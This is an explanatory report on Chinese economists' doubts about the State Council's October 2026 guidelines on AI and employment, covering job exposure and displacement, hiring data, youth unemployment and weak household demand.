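# Chinese economists' critiques of the State Council's October 2026 AI employment guidelines

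## The guidelines and the survey of economists

On 23 October 2026 the General Office of the State Council, which runs the daily business of China's cabinet, published guidelines on artificial intelligence (AI) and employment. The government holds that China can spread AI throughout its economy while keeping employment stable, provided that officials steer the technology towards creating jobs and support the workers who lose out. Many Chinese economists doubt that the government has the means to do this. They expect AI to eliminate jobs faster than viable new ones appear, in an economy where demand is already weak, and they are unsure who would pay for the retraining and social security that might help displaced workers.

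Four days later, James Farquharson (2026) summarized these doubts in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, a short survey for Sinification, a newsletter on policy debates among Chinese scholars and officials. The economists probably wrote much of this material before the guidelines came out, so they usually criticize the government's general approach and only sometimes the October text.

### What the guidelines contain

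The General Office issued the guidelines as No. 29 of 2026 in its Guobanfa series. Their full title translates as "Opinions on Adapting to the Development of AI Technology and Helping to Build an Employment-Friendly Mode of Development", and they are dated 16 October, a week before publication. *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), on the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), reproduces the full Chinese text from the central government's website. The guidelines are addressed to provincial governments and to the ministries and agencies under the State Council. Opinions of this kind are instructions to officials, not legislation. Employers appear in them mostly as parties for officials to encourage or guide.

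The 18 tasks fall into six areas.

| Area | Tasks | One measure |
|---|---|---|
| Creating jobs with AI | 1–4 | AI-based firms and specialised smaller firms that qualify can use a special loan programme for employers that keep or add staff |
| Employment-friendly ways of adopting AI | 5–7 | Officials who review certain AI projects assess the risk to jobs at the same time |
| Workers' digital skills | 8–9 | Local governments fit training courses to demand in the AI sector and encourage graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed to enrol |
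| Employment services | 10–12 | Agencies use AI to work out which support policies suit a person and send that person the details |
| Labour rights and social security | 13–15 | The government widens a pilot scheme of injury cover for platform workers and others in new forms of employment |
| Monitoring and response | 16–18 | The government runs a dedicated survey of AI's effects on employment |

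The guidelines contain no spending figure, employment target or deadline. The funding sources that the General Office names are for companies (through state investment funds and the loan programme) or research. Officials are to provide workers who lose their jobs to AI with career advice, training, job referrals and help with starting a business, and to pay unemployment benefit in full and on time to those with insurance. Both promises include the phrase "in accordance with regulations" (按规定), which ties them to existing entitlements, and neither adds a new benefit.

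The task on income distribution mainly covers pay systems for AI staff and incentives for highly skilled people, with some encouragement for firms to invest in AI services for public benefit. In one sentence under social security, the General Office asks officials to make good use of the gains from AI to protect jobs and livelihoods, without specifying a mechanism. Money may still follow, since the labour and planning departments at each level of government are responsible for turning the tasks into policy. But much of the economists' doubt is about funding, and the October text does not resolve it.

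### From AI+ to the guidelines

Chinese policy on AI and jobs grew out of a policy for spreading AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually shortened to AI+, is dated 21 August 2025, and the government released it five days later. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated it, describes the policy as one of faster adoption across virtually every industry and segment of society between 2025 and 2035. The State Council wants smart devices, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 (国务院, 2025).

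Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that more than 30% of manufacturers with annual main business revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025. This figure can't show exactly how far industry is from the AI+ targets, because it counts firms while the targets measure the spread of products. Still, a large share of Chinese manufacturers had yet to adopt AI at all when the labour ministry began to work on a response.

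The same AI+ document already had a passage on jobs. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, reported that the State Council told officials to assess the employment risks of AI applications and to guide innovation resources towards uses with more potential to create jobs. The General Office repeats the second instruction almost word for word in the October guidelines. Matt Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, recalls that some people found the passage contradictory because a government worried about job losses was pressing every industry to adopt the technology that might cause them.

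Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, also has some evidence of how fast the worry grew. In early 2024 and again in early 2026, Sheehan asked about a dozen people who inform Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks. Employment came sixth the first time and second the next, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, and a dozen hand-picked respondents can indicate only a mood. Several members of the same policy community separately told Sheehan that public anger in 2024 over Baidu's driverless taxis in Wuhan had helped to change that mood. A local taxi company had accused the driverless taxis of taking drivers' livelihoods. At the time, young people were struggling to find work and many employees were seeing their pay cut.

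On 27 January 2026, the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security said that it would issue a document on AI's impact on the job market, as Li (2026) reported in *New policies seek to boost employment*. The ministry's spokesman, Cui Pengcheng, was already using the phrase "employment-friendly mode of development", which later went into the title of the guidelines, according to Huanqiu (环球网) in *聚焦稳就业保权益 一揽子民生政策将出* (2026). The headline urban unemployment rate, which had averaged 5.2% in 2025, did not point to a crisis at that time. In March, China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, included a short commitment to address the effect of AI and other new technologies on employment.

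Then, on 17 June, the State Council released a five-year plan for an "employment-first" strategy. *China to streamline its employment structure* (Zou, 2026) lists the plan's general aims, including overall stability, fuller employment and a better match between people and jobs. LexisNexis' *State Council Issues the Plan for Implementing the Employment-first Strategy* sets out its nine key tasks, which range from macroeconomic policy to early warning of job losses. One of them is the "sound development" of flexible employment, the official category for work outside a standard labour contract. The plan presents AI chiefly as a source of jobs. The October guidelines repeat that hope and add more on how to respond if jobs are lost.

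### Prudence in labour-intensive industries

Farquharson singles out a passage in the sixth task where the General Office tells officials to be prudent about the scope, intensity and pace of AI use in labour-intensive industries and to minimise the shock to workers. Just before this passage, it gives priority to AI in posts that are dangerous or short of workers. It then encourages firms to try out a buffer period, with early notice for affected staff and help in moving to other work.

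Farquharson writes that official documents had discussed the risk to jobs before, but that such an unequivocal call to slow adoption from a body with this much authority is new. The earlier texts mostly support this claim. The AI+ passage on jobs is about assessing risks and steering innovation, and does not mention the speed of adoption. The State Council's June plan came closer by prioritising stable employment in labour-intensive industries, as Huang reported in *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*. In October, the General Office went further and addressed managing how quickly a technology enters an industry. The idea was already in circulation, though. Bloomberg's *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights* (2026) describes a June newspaper commentary that urged caution over AI whose sole purpose is to use less labour,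 and that wanted government authorities, not just the market, to have a say in such decisions.

Several writers in the Chinese press reject the reading that the government wants to slow AI down. A commentary in *Beijing Daily* (北京日报), *应对人工智能就业冲击务必要“早一步”* (2026), says the aim is for workers to prepare a step earlier, and that "slowing" does not mean holding back deployment. A Renmin University professor makes the same distinction in *China Education Daily* (中国教育报), *有效减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), and adds that unrestrained replacement would cause unemployment that society could not bear, and with it resistance to AI itself. Liu Xiaozhong (刘晓忠) goes further in an editorial for the financial outlet Yicai, *先立后破，为人工智能应用破局营造可控边界* (2026), denying that the guidelines are a conservative brake at all and summing them up as "build first, then break". Liu argues that AI mainly makes workers more productive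 and that the fear of mass replacement rests more on speculation than on evidence.

The disagreement comes partly from the Chinese wording. In the title of the sixth task, "slowing" (减缓) applies to the replacement of workers, while in the passage on labour-intensive industries, "pace" (节奏) applies to the use of AI. Farquharson is therefore right about those industries, where the text gives officials grounds to hold AI back, and the Chinese commentators are right about the economy as a whole. The practical effect depends on which industries count as labour-intensive, a term the General Office doesn't define.

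All the text around the passage favours adoption, as Farquharson also points out. The first task begins with deeper implementation of AI+. Eastern provinces are to build up core AI industries, while central and western provinces take on work such as data labelling and the manufacture of smart devices. Small firms are to get cheaper and simpler AI tools, in the expectation that this will help them hire. Universities and vocational schools are to add urgently needed AI courses at an exceptional pace. The government treats caution in labour-intensive industries as a way to gain time for retraining while the technology spreads everywhere else.

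### The Sinification survey

Farquharson published the survey on 27 October 2026 as a preview of a paper with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, which was to publish the full version in its digital library. The preview condenses the argument into twelve key points. Most of them draw on what Chinese economists and other scholars write for the public, in places such as the messaging platform WeChat and an online archive of academic essays. A few draw on other material, such as social media users' complaints about low pay and dull tasks in new AI jobs.

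The survey is one author's reading of a debate rather than an opinion poll, and the scholars in it are not a statistical sample. The key points contain no economists' names or counts. They attribute views to "many", "several" or "some", and one warning to a single person. Farquharson reports "near unanimity" that AI will hurt employment and incomes in the near term, but this describes the writers covered, and economists who see no problem have less reason to write about one. Farquharson finds no consensus among these writers on whether AI will create enough jobs in the long run.

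Economists who hold such views can be very close to the state. Cai Fang, one of China's leading labour economists, is a former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a post with the rank of vice-minister. On 19 June 2026 Cai argued on the front page of *Study Times*, a Party newspaper, that living wages should replace minimum wages and that older people should receive basic pensions without having paid in, as Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* recounts. Cai had already set out a theory of AI's effects on Chinese employment in a book. A translation of its introduction, titled *Cai Fang* (2026), appeared in February.

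Economists writing before the General Office published the guidelines could object to the government's approach but not to the document itself. Cai's two texts came out four and eight months before publication, and the state media pieces that Farquharson cites for contrast date from May and July. Farquharson's article appeared only four days after publication, too soon for much scholarly literature to form.

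Doubts about funding for retraining and social security apply fully to the October guidelines, because the General Office specified no amounts. The complaint that the authorities prefer retraining to protecting existing jobs applies only in part. Farquharson directs it at state media, and in the sixth task the General Office asks officials and firms to protect existing jobs, though only in soft terms.

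Fewer reactions are known to have come after publication, and some of these are favourable. Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, told *Beijing Daily* (北京日报), in *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击* (2026), that the guidelines are forward-looking and aim to prevent a huge short-term shock to the labour market. Zhang sees no need to magnify the anxiety, since the state can regulate the pace of AI and growing service industries can absorb workers. But Zhang still assumes the short-term shock will happen, and argues that earlier internet technology connected people, while AI stands out for its ability to replace them. Chen Bing and Ni Lebing (陈 and 尼, 2026) are more critical. In *AI技术过度应用如何冲击就业*, they want the authorities to specify which projects need an employment assessment, what data it should use, and what happens when the result is bad.

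Other experts spoke about AI and jobs around the time of publication without clearly addressing the guidelines. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) quotes Cai, who told a conference that the impact was highly uncertain and called for institutions to be ready before it arrives. It also quotes Wei Qijia, a researcher at a centre under the government's planning agency, who warned against both exaggerating the effect and avoiding the problem, and suggested regulating job losses that bring society no matching benefit.

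### Exposure, displacement, demand and deflation

Much of the argument depends on four terms, including exposure and displacement. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do, whether or not anyone has lost work. Displacement is the actual loss of jobs, hours or pay because AI does work that people did. Exposure is much easier to measure, and writers often confuse the two. A finding that AI could do half the tasks in an occupation does not mean that half the people in it will lose their jobs. In August 2026, Li Lixing and Wang Anqi of Peking University reviewed the research on AI, jobs and inequality in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等* (李 and 王, 2026). They conclude that the outcome depends, among other things, on whether firms adopt the technology, which tasks it replaces or improves, and how firms reorganise. They ask for better measures of actual adoption.

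Fortune (2026) reported a case in which exposure to AI is hard to distinguish from displacement by it. A manager in Beijing asked Fei Zhaojun, a programmer, whether AI could soon replace humans in coding jobs. Two weeks later, the company laid off Fei and about 160 colleagues. The manager's question was about exposure. The layoffs count as displacement only if AI was the reason for them, which the timing makes plausible but doesn't prove.

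The other two terms describe the economy as a whole. Effective demand is spending that people and firms can afford and choose to make. A family that wants a new refrigerator adds nothing to effective demand if it can't afford one because a parent has lost a wage, or if it saves the money because the parents fear losing their jobs. Deflation is a sustained fall in the general price level, rather than in the price of a single product. Many of the economists in the survey fear that AI will worsen deflation in China by taking away wages that people would have spent. Firms that can't raise their prices would then have a stronger reason to cut their wage bills, using AI where it can do the work.

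## Will jobs disappear faster than new ones appear?

Nearly all the economists in the Sinification survey, whatever they think of the long run, expect AI to destroy jobs in the near term faster than viable new ones appear. This claim depends on how many jobs are exposed to AI, how many workers it has already displaced and, most of all, how long new work takes to arrive. Researchers have measured exposure in some detail. Evidence of actual losses is thinner and comes mostly from job advertisements and individual layoffs. There are arguments from theory and history about how long new work takes to arrive, but very little data.

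### Why losses could come first

In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, published in July 2024, Cai argued that AI differs from earlier machines in three ways. First, it can replace almost every kind of work, intellectual as well as physical. Second, its progress is accelerating. By Cai's count, 47 years passed between Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and a computer's victory over the world chess champion, and about 20 more before a program beat the best Go players, but only one year separated ChatGPT from the video generator Sora. Third, large models cost so much to build and run that their owners must find paying uses for them, and the obvious use is to raise labour productivity so that firms need fewer people.

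The milestones are hand-picked, so they illustrate the acceleration but don't measure it. The point about cost is harder to dismiss because it concerns what customers are paying for. But a firm that needs fewer people for each unit of output may cut its prices, sell more and end up hiring. Cai's argument explains why firms would try to save on labour, but not how large the net loss of jobs will be.

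Economists often treat the problem as a race between automation and the invention of new tasks. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi set out the best-known model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2018. In it, the economy performs a range of tasks numbered from *N* − 1 up to *N*. Machines do the tasks below a threshold, *I*, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, the share of national income that goes to labour is

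labour share = *N* − *I*

Automation raises *I*, which shrinks labour's share of income, while new tasks raise *N*, which enlarges it because people at first do new tasks better than machines. If labour's share is 60%, and automation takes away 10 percentage points while new tasks add 4, the share falls to 54%. The model describes income rather than the number of jobs, but Li and Wang note that employment and wages may also suffer when *I* rises faster than *N*.

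Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li (2026), in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*, argue that this model is too optimistic about AI because AI, unlike industrial robots, can learn by itself. When they add that ability to the model, it predicts a harsher effect on employment and possibly more polarised incomes. In the original version, new tasks provide work for people, but a system that learns might soon do those tasks too. This is a theoretical result, and its practical importance depends on how quickly AI masters new work. The three economists propose a planned reduction in statutory working hours to lessen the effect on workers.

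### What the figure of 70 million measures

Press reports often say that AI threatens 70 million Chinese workers, a figure that Bloomberg and The Next Web's *China's state-run Workers' Daily calls for a 'dam' to protect labour rights* both credit to Citigroup, the American bank. Both articles are about a June editorial in *Workers' Daily*, the newspaper of China's official trade unions, so it is easy to mistake the figure for the unions' own estimate. In the editorial, *As the AI Wave Rolls In*, Zhang (2026) writes only that AI-related problems affect a limited number of workers so far.

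The bank's chief China economist, Xiangrong Yu, explained the estimate in Citi's *China's AI-Driven New Economy* (2026), a podcast recorded on 9 April. Yu said about 30% of Chinese employment has high exposure to AI, and "out of that" about 9.6%, or around 70 million jobs, could be at risk of displacement. The 9.6% must be a share of all jobs, not just the exposed ones as "out of that" suggests. Seventy million is 9.6% of about 730 million, roughly the number of people working in China. Citi's *AI Transition* (2026), an article published eight days later, also treats 9.6% as a share of all jobs.

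The figure is therefore an estimate of exposure that covers only the jobs Citi sees as at risk of replacement. Citi gives no date for it in either place. Bloomberg wrote that AI "eventually" threatens to displace 70 million workers, while The Next Web left out that word.

Citi itself found little displacement by April. Its survey of 1,800 people suggests that Chinese users had mostly taken up AI on their own and that few employers had formally introduced it. The survey is weak evidence about layoffs because it covered people's use of chatbots, not employers' staffing decisions. The youngest respondents were the most worried about their own jobs, although they used AI less.

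Other researchers have measured exposure to AI by occupation. According to Li and Wang, Zhang Dandan and colleagues analysed about 1.25 million Zhaopin job advertisements from January 2018 to May 2024. They matched the duties in each advertisement to a list of 2,087 work activities, used AI to score how far a language model could take over each activity, and combined the scores. The results resemble an American index but don't match it exactly, partly because jobs with the same title can involve different work in the two countries. Hou (2025) reports in *Workforce rides AI wave as new roles emerge* that accountants, editors and junior programmers were more exposed than many manual workers.

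Estimates of how many employers have adopted AI vary widely. Li and Wang cite adoption by about 20% of firms in the national economic census, 25.5% of small and micro businesses in a Peking University survey in early 2026, and, for generative AI, about 25% of listed companies at the end of 2025. Chan and Fu (2026) report in *Workers in China worry over being replaced* that the market research firm IDC puts the share of industrial enterprises using AI models and agents at 47.5% in 2025, up from 9.6% a year earlier. These figures cover different firms and technologies, so they don't form a single trend. A company that uses AI in one office also counts the same as one that has reorganised all its work. Still, if adoption is rising even half as fast as IDC's figures imply, findings from a few years ago may be a poor guide to how employers behave now.

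### Job advertisements and layoffs

Some of the clearest recent signs of change come from Zhaopin, a large recruitment platform. In *How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China*, Sangdan Baimu and Tang compare hiring demand on the platform in the first quarter of 2026 with demand a year earlier.

| Type of job | Change in hiring demand |
|---|---|
| Editing | −29% |
| Customer service | −23% |
| Visual design | −21% |
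| AI engineers | +17% |
| AI trainers and similar data roles | +17% |
| Jobs requiring skills with large language models | +73% |
| AI product managers | +81% |

The declines are in work that language and image models can do. But percentages without totals can't show whether the losses exceed the gains. If employers had advertised 100,000 editing jobs and 10,000 AI product manager jobs a year earlier, the changes in the table would mean 29,000 fewer openings for editors and 8,100 more for product managers. The growing categories also overlap, because many AI engineers need skills with large language models.

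Job advertisements measure firms' wish to hire, not employment. Li and Wang add that what firms post online may differ from what they need, and that one large Chinese dataset under-represents traditional industries and low-skilled work. But a company can shrink by not replacing people who leave, and hiring data would show this before unemployment figures did.

Translation is an example of why the numbers are hard to interpret. Recruitment of translators fell sharply in 2024 and had begun to recover by 2026. Li Qiang, a vice-president of Zhaopin, told Sangdan Baimu and Tang that employers are merging several positions into one and now want a single person who can translate, negotiate, receive clients and handle cross-cultural communication. A recovery in advertisements could therefore leave fewer people employed than before, perhaps on worse terms. A part-time translator in Chengdu told Chan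 and Fu that pay in the industry had fallen by more than half over the years.

The reported layoffs rarely have a single cause. Wu Qiong (a pseudonym), a data analyst interviewed by Sangdan Baimu and Tang, lost her job in April when her employer dismissed, by her estimate, more than 60% of its staff. She had already automated her own repetitive reports at her boss's request, which made her work dispensable. The company also had a financial reason to cut staff. Its move into AI had not made a profit because the cost of running the models rose while clients' budgets stayed fixed.

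Music streaming platforms dismissed contractors because they believed AI could sort and label songs. The remaining employees had to do the work instead, and enquiries that used to take five minutes took half a day. The contractors lost their jobs even though AI did not take over their work, so this is not displacement in the strict sense. Managers' expectations of AI can lead them to cut jobs before the technology is good enough to do the work.

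Chan and Fu report that Chinese technology giants have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI. No one has shown how large that part is. The Next Web reports that some companies reduce their staff in stages to stay below 10% of the workforce, the level at which the labour authorities become involved. The dedicated employment survey that the General Office ordered in October could show how many of the cuts are due to AI if it asks employers why they cut posts.

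### What studies of Chinese employers found

Published research supports the optimists more than the Sinification survey might suggest. In a study that Li and Wang review, Hu Lianyi and colleagues (2026) combined job advertisements with patents to estimate AI's effect on hiring between 2015 and 2021. They divided each occupation's exposure into three parts: tasks that AI learns easily, where they expected it to replace workers; tasks that it learns with difficulty, where they expected it to help workers; and newly added tasks. They credit AI with a net gain of about 1.137 million positions from 2016 to 2021, or 2.6% of the new positions on the job platform.

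This is good evidence that AI need not reduce the demand for labour in its early years. But the study ends before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Employers then had no general-purpose assistant for writing, translation and programming.

Zhang Yi and Jiang Shan (2026) examined more than five million online advertisements for part-time work from July 2022 to June 2023. They found that the arrival of ChatGPT lowered daily pay by about 19.9% in the most exposed jobs, such as web editing, programming, translation, design and writing. They attribute the fall to weaker demand from employers rather than to more people looking for such work.

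The effect is strikingly large for so short a period, and there is reason for caution. China abandoned its zero-Covid controls within days of ChatGPT's release. Comparing more and less exposed jobs removes shocks that affect all of them equally, but the reopening may have shifted demand away from online work in particular. The study also covers casual jobs, where employers can change pay quickly. Staff with contracts might see a smaller or later change.

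Studies of firms mostly find that AI shifts employment between types of job rather than causing total employment to collapse. Li and Wang summarise several in which AI reduces demand for routine, low-skilled work, increases it for technical, managerial and social roles, and may raise the firm's total employment. By contrast, Zhang Dandan, in a conversation published by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, described research by Lu Jun in which demand grows for low-skilled workers and shrinks for middle-skilled ones. Zhang gave the example of polishing wheel hubs for electric cars, where machines do about 90% of the work and people finish the edges and awkward shapes.

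Job growth at firms that adopt AI does not prove job growth across the economy. These firms tend to be more productive and better managed to begin with, so they might have hired more people anyway. They may also win customers from competitors, and a study that follows only the adopters would miss any jobs lost at those competitors.

### The slowdown as an alternative explanation

China would have a difficult labour market even without AI. Sangdan Baimu and Tang attribute layoffs mainly to falling company revenue and the broader economic slowdown. AI gives struggling companies a way to maintain output with fewer people. Economists at Bloomberg say growing high-tech industries don't create enough jobs to replace those lost in manufacturing, construction and finance.

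Comparing jobs within each industry could help separate the effects of AI from those of the slowdown. Demand should fall by similar amounts for jobs that AI can do and jobs that it can't if the slowdown alone explains weak hiring, but further for the jobs AI can do if AI also contributed. Zhang and Jiang's results point to an effect of AI in part-time work, while the Zhaopin figures cover too few occupations for this comparison.

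Yicai Global's *AI's Impact on Employment Not Yet Seen in Global Economic Data* (2026) reports that Cai told the Bund Summit, a financial conference in Shanghai, that AI's effect on employment had not yet appeared in global macroeconomic data, though there were signs of it in recruitment. Productivity gains from AI are likely to follow a J-curve, with poor results at first and better ones once firms have reorganised around the technology. Cai warned that firms may replace workers before those gains arrive.

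That explanation is plausible but hard to refute for now, because an economist who expected no serious effect would also predict little change in the data. The first evidence that could distinguish the two views should come from the workers employers hire last and need to train most.

### Graduates and the loss of entry-level work

About 12.7 million students were due to graduate from Chinese universities in 2026. The government's target for the year is 12 million new urban jobs for workers of every age and background, although retirements also open up posts. Chan and Fu report that unemployment among non-students aged 16 to 24 is about 15%, roughly three times the overall urban rate. Farquharson lists shrinking opportunities for a growing number of graduates among the economists' main concerns.

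China's youth unemployment was high before AI could have caused it. The National Bureau of Statistics put the rate at 21.3% in June 2023, using an older method that included students, when few Chinese firms could have replaced staff with generative AI. AI could still make recovery harder by removing the jobs in which graduates learn a profession.

Li and Wang explain why AI could reduce the hiring of junior staff even though it often helps beginners most. In experiments with customer service staff and programmers, the least experienced people gained the most from AI assistance. But junior employees do much of the standardised office work, such as gathering information, checking documents and preparing simple analyses. If AI can do these tasks, an employer may keep its senior staff and hire fewer juniors. Beginners then lose the training as well as the wage, and the firm may later have too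 few experienced people.

The strongest evidence comes from the United States. Li and Wang cite a study of payroll records which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of more experienced workers in those occupations held steady or grew. Another study, using job advertisements and CVs, found that American firms that adopted generative AI had cut junior hiring markedly since 2023. Li and Wang do not report an equivalent result for China, and they list the effect on interns, new graduates and junior office staff as a research priority.

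Chinese studies suggest that employers are asking more of applicants. Hu and colleagues found that AI raised demand for people with experience, scientific or technical training and a mix of skills. Demand also rose for people with secondary schooling and for those with postgraduate degrees. A new graduate with only a bachelor's degree and no work history fits neither group well.

Yu Hang and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.62 million matches between applicants and jobs from January 2021 to July 2025. One of their measures was vertical mismatch, which PKU BiMBA, a business school at Peking University, explains as highly educated people taking jobs that need fewer qualifications. Mismatch grew across the labour market, but vertical mismatch fell in relative terms in exposed occupations after large language models arrived, partly because employers there described their needs more clearly and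 raised their requirements. The people they hired were better suited to the work, and less qualified applicants had a harder time getting in.

AI can also displace more experienced workers. Sangdan Baimu and Tang describe a video editor who lost her job to lower-paid, less experienced workers because AI tools had reduced the skill the job required. AI could therefore lead employers to hire more beginners in some occupations, though at lower pay. Citi still considers young workers more exposed than others. The Next Web, citing a Reuters analysis, reports that 13.6% of people in their twenties are at high risk of displacement, compared with 9.6% overall.

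China's ageing population will leave it short of workers in the 2040s, but that does not give a 2026 graduate a first job. By 2050, China will have fewer than two people of working age for each retiree. Chan and Fu quote Xuenan Cao, a professor who studies technology and society, who argues that automation could partly make up for the shrinking workforce rather than simply threaten it.

### Earlier technologies and the Engels' pause

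The main argument for optimism is that machines have eliminated many kinds of work since the Industrial Revolution, and new kinds have appeared each time. Even Cai accepts that the economists who believed this have repeatedly been right. Experts linked to China's labour ministry have argued that new AI-related jobs could equal or exceed those lost, as Geopolitechs reports. Official media have also been optimistic, for example in People's Daily Online's *AI reshaping the job market, creating new opportunities* (2026).

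China's experience with industrial robots partly supports this argument. Li and Wang report that most studies found robots did not inevitably reduce total employment, because firms that installed them cut their costs, gained market share and could hire more people. The benefits went mainly to workers in non-routine jobs, while those in routine jobs bore most of the burden of adjusting.

History is less encouraging about who gets the new work and what it pays. According to research by David Autor that Li and Wang summarise, new US jobs for people without a degree were often in production, offices and sales between 1940 and 1980, but more often in low-paid personal services after that. New tasks continued to appear, but they no longer offered the same route to a middle income.

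Workers' incomes can also stagnate for a long time while the economy grows. The economic historian Robert Allen called such a period in Britain the "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. In the first half of the nineteenth century, output per worker rose while real wages barely moved and profits took a growing share of national income. From about mid-century, wages rose in line with productivity.

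The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of income. If output per worker is 100 and labour receives 60% of it, the average wage is 60. If output per worker then rises to 140 while labour's share falls to about 43%, the average wage is still 60. Output per worker has grown by 40%, and the owners of capital have received all of the gain. In the task model, this happens when automation outpaces the creation of new tasks for a long time.

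Average wages can still rise when labour's share of output falls. If output had risen to 160 in the same example, the average wage would have reached almost 69. Autor and B. N. Kausik (2026), whose work Li and Wang also review, estimate that further automation could raise average wages in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries even as labour's share declines. Whether AI brings an Engels' pause to China therefore depends on how much it adds to output as well as how many tasks it takes over.

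The British case supports the economists' fears about incomes, because it shows that a technology can enrich a country for decades before most workers benefit. But employment did not collapse across the British economy, so a prediction of large net job losses needs a further argument, such as Cai's that AI can replace a much wider range of work than the steam engine could.

### How long new work might take

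Some scholars hope that AI will create more employment. Zhou Tianyong, an economist at Dongbei University of Finance and Economics, replies, "This is a hypothesis. Even if it proves correct, how long will it take?" (quoted in Farquharson 2026, *Zhou Tianyong*). Zhou was a deputy director of the research office at the Central Party School, where the Communist Party trains officials, from 2005 to 2010. Farquharson's article appeared on 4 November, after the guidelines, but Zhou was responding to a general expectation among scholars, not to the General Office's text.

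A delay between job losses and new jobs matters even if every lost job is eventually replaced. Suppose that the 70 million jobs in Citi's estimate disappear evenly over ten years, and that each is replaced three years later. Seven million jobs would disappear each year, and from the third year to the tenth about 21 million people would be waiting for a replacement at any one time. With a six-year delay, the number would reach 42 million. These periods are only illustrations, because Citi gives no timetable. Slower AI adoption in labour-intensive industries would reduce the number of jobs lost each year, and successful retraining would shorten the wait.

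Cai expects the wait for new jobs to grow longer. In the 2024 essay, Cai argues that the people who get the new, more skilled jobs are usually not those who lost the old ones, and may not even be from the same generation. Employment can therefore recover on average even if some workers never return to similar jobs.

Cai lists four other options for displaced workers. They can move to less productive industries, usually for lower pay and with less security. They can enter the few industries where demand is strong but productivity is hard to raise, such as the performing arts. New kinds of consumption may create jobs that nobody can yet describe, though such consumption may take years to develop. Finally, society may decide to treat activities such as writing without a publisher as employment and pay for them, which would require public money.

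At the Bund Summit, Cai concentrated on services. Cai said the government should cultivate industries with highly elastic demand and relatively low labour productivity, because they have room to create jobs. Demand is elastic if people buy much more of something when its price falls or their incomes rise. Low productivity, though usually a weakness, helps create jobs here because each additional sale requires more labour. If households had more money to spend on care, education or entertainment, those industries would need to hire many people.

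The economic models that Li and Wang review contain a similar mechanism. When a product requires several tasks that cannot easily replace one another, automating some makes them cheap and leaves the human tasks relatively scarce and valuable. A hospital with excellent diagnostic software still needs nurses, and their work may make up a larger share of its costs than before. People also tend to spend more on labour-intensive services such as health care and education as their incomes rise. Both effects would move workers into services without a government programme, unless AI becomes able to do the remaining tasks too.

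Citi doubts that services can play this role as they did in the past. Yu says they used to take in people who had lost factory jobs but are now among the sectors most exposed to AI. This objection is strongest for office-based and online services, where language models can do much of the work, and weaker for nursing or childcare, which need someone to be physically present. Cai, too, conceded in 2024 that such industries could not expand without limit.

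Demand may be the tighter constraint. Farquharson reports concern among the economists that ageing could encourage firms to automate while limiting effective demand for services. An older population needs more care, but pensioners on low incomes can't buy much of it, and families who fear for their jobs may provide it themselves. The service sector can absorb displaced workers quickly only if enough households are able and willing to pay for services.

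## How AI layoffs could deepen weak demand

Wages pay for much of what Chinese households buy, so a company that dismisses workers also takes customers away from other companies. The economists' central argument is that thin profit margins and falling returns on investment push firms to cut costs with AI, which starts a cycle. Displaced workers lose income and spend less, which holds down prices. Weaker sales then push firms to replace more workers.

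Farquharson reports that several economists fear this cycle even though they accept that AI could revive productivity. Two economists described much of it at a conference in Shanghai in September 2026. *AI Boom Could Undermine China's Push for Consumption-Led Growth, Economists Warn* (Bao, 2026) reports that Huang Yiping, dean of the National School of Development at Peking University, expects AI to expand supply but thinks it may also hurt employment and widen the wealth gap. Huang warned that this could make China's shortage of demand chronic. Luo Zhiheng, chief economist at Yuekai Securities, said that AI reduces workers' share of national income because it is a capital-intensive industry.

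### An economy with more supply than demand

Household consumption made up 40.0% of China's GDP in 2025, according to *以畅通经济循环提升居民消费率* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*. It cites World Bank averages for 2024 of 48.8% in upper-middle-income countries and 58.6% in high-income ones. Part of the gap comes from lower prices in China. Health services there cost about 31% of the U.S. level in 2021, so similar care added less to measured consumption.

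China's consumption may be less weak than the official household survey suggests. In *弄清中国的消费数据* (2026), the commentator Qin Shuo (秦朔) compares the 44.3 trillion yuan in retail sales of goods in 2025 with the 22.3 trillion that the survey implies people spent on goods. Purchases by companies and public bodies explain some of the difference, but better-off households also tend to under-report their income.

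The trend is clearer in 2026, when households saved more of what they earned. Real income per person grew 4.4% in the first nine months, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). Real spending per person grew only 2.7%, according to 第一财经's *商务部：前三季度最终消费支出对经济增长的贡献率为46.7%* (2026). The World Bank's *China Economic Update* (2026) puts the saving rate at 32.4% early in the year, up from 29.6% before the pandemic. The bank attributes the rise to uncertain incomes and falling property prices. House prices, which began falling well before ChatGPT's release, had dropped 23% in real terms since July 2021.

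Exports filled part of the gap. Household and government consumption together provided 46.7% of economic growth in the first three quarters. Total domestic demand provided just over 70%, according to 每经网's *国家统计局答每经问* (2026), so investment provided about a quarter and net exports nearly 30%. Net exports had provided only 15.3% in the first quarter, according to the World Bank, which means growth came to depend more on foreign buyers as the year went on.

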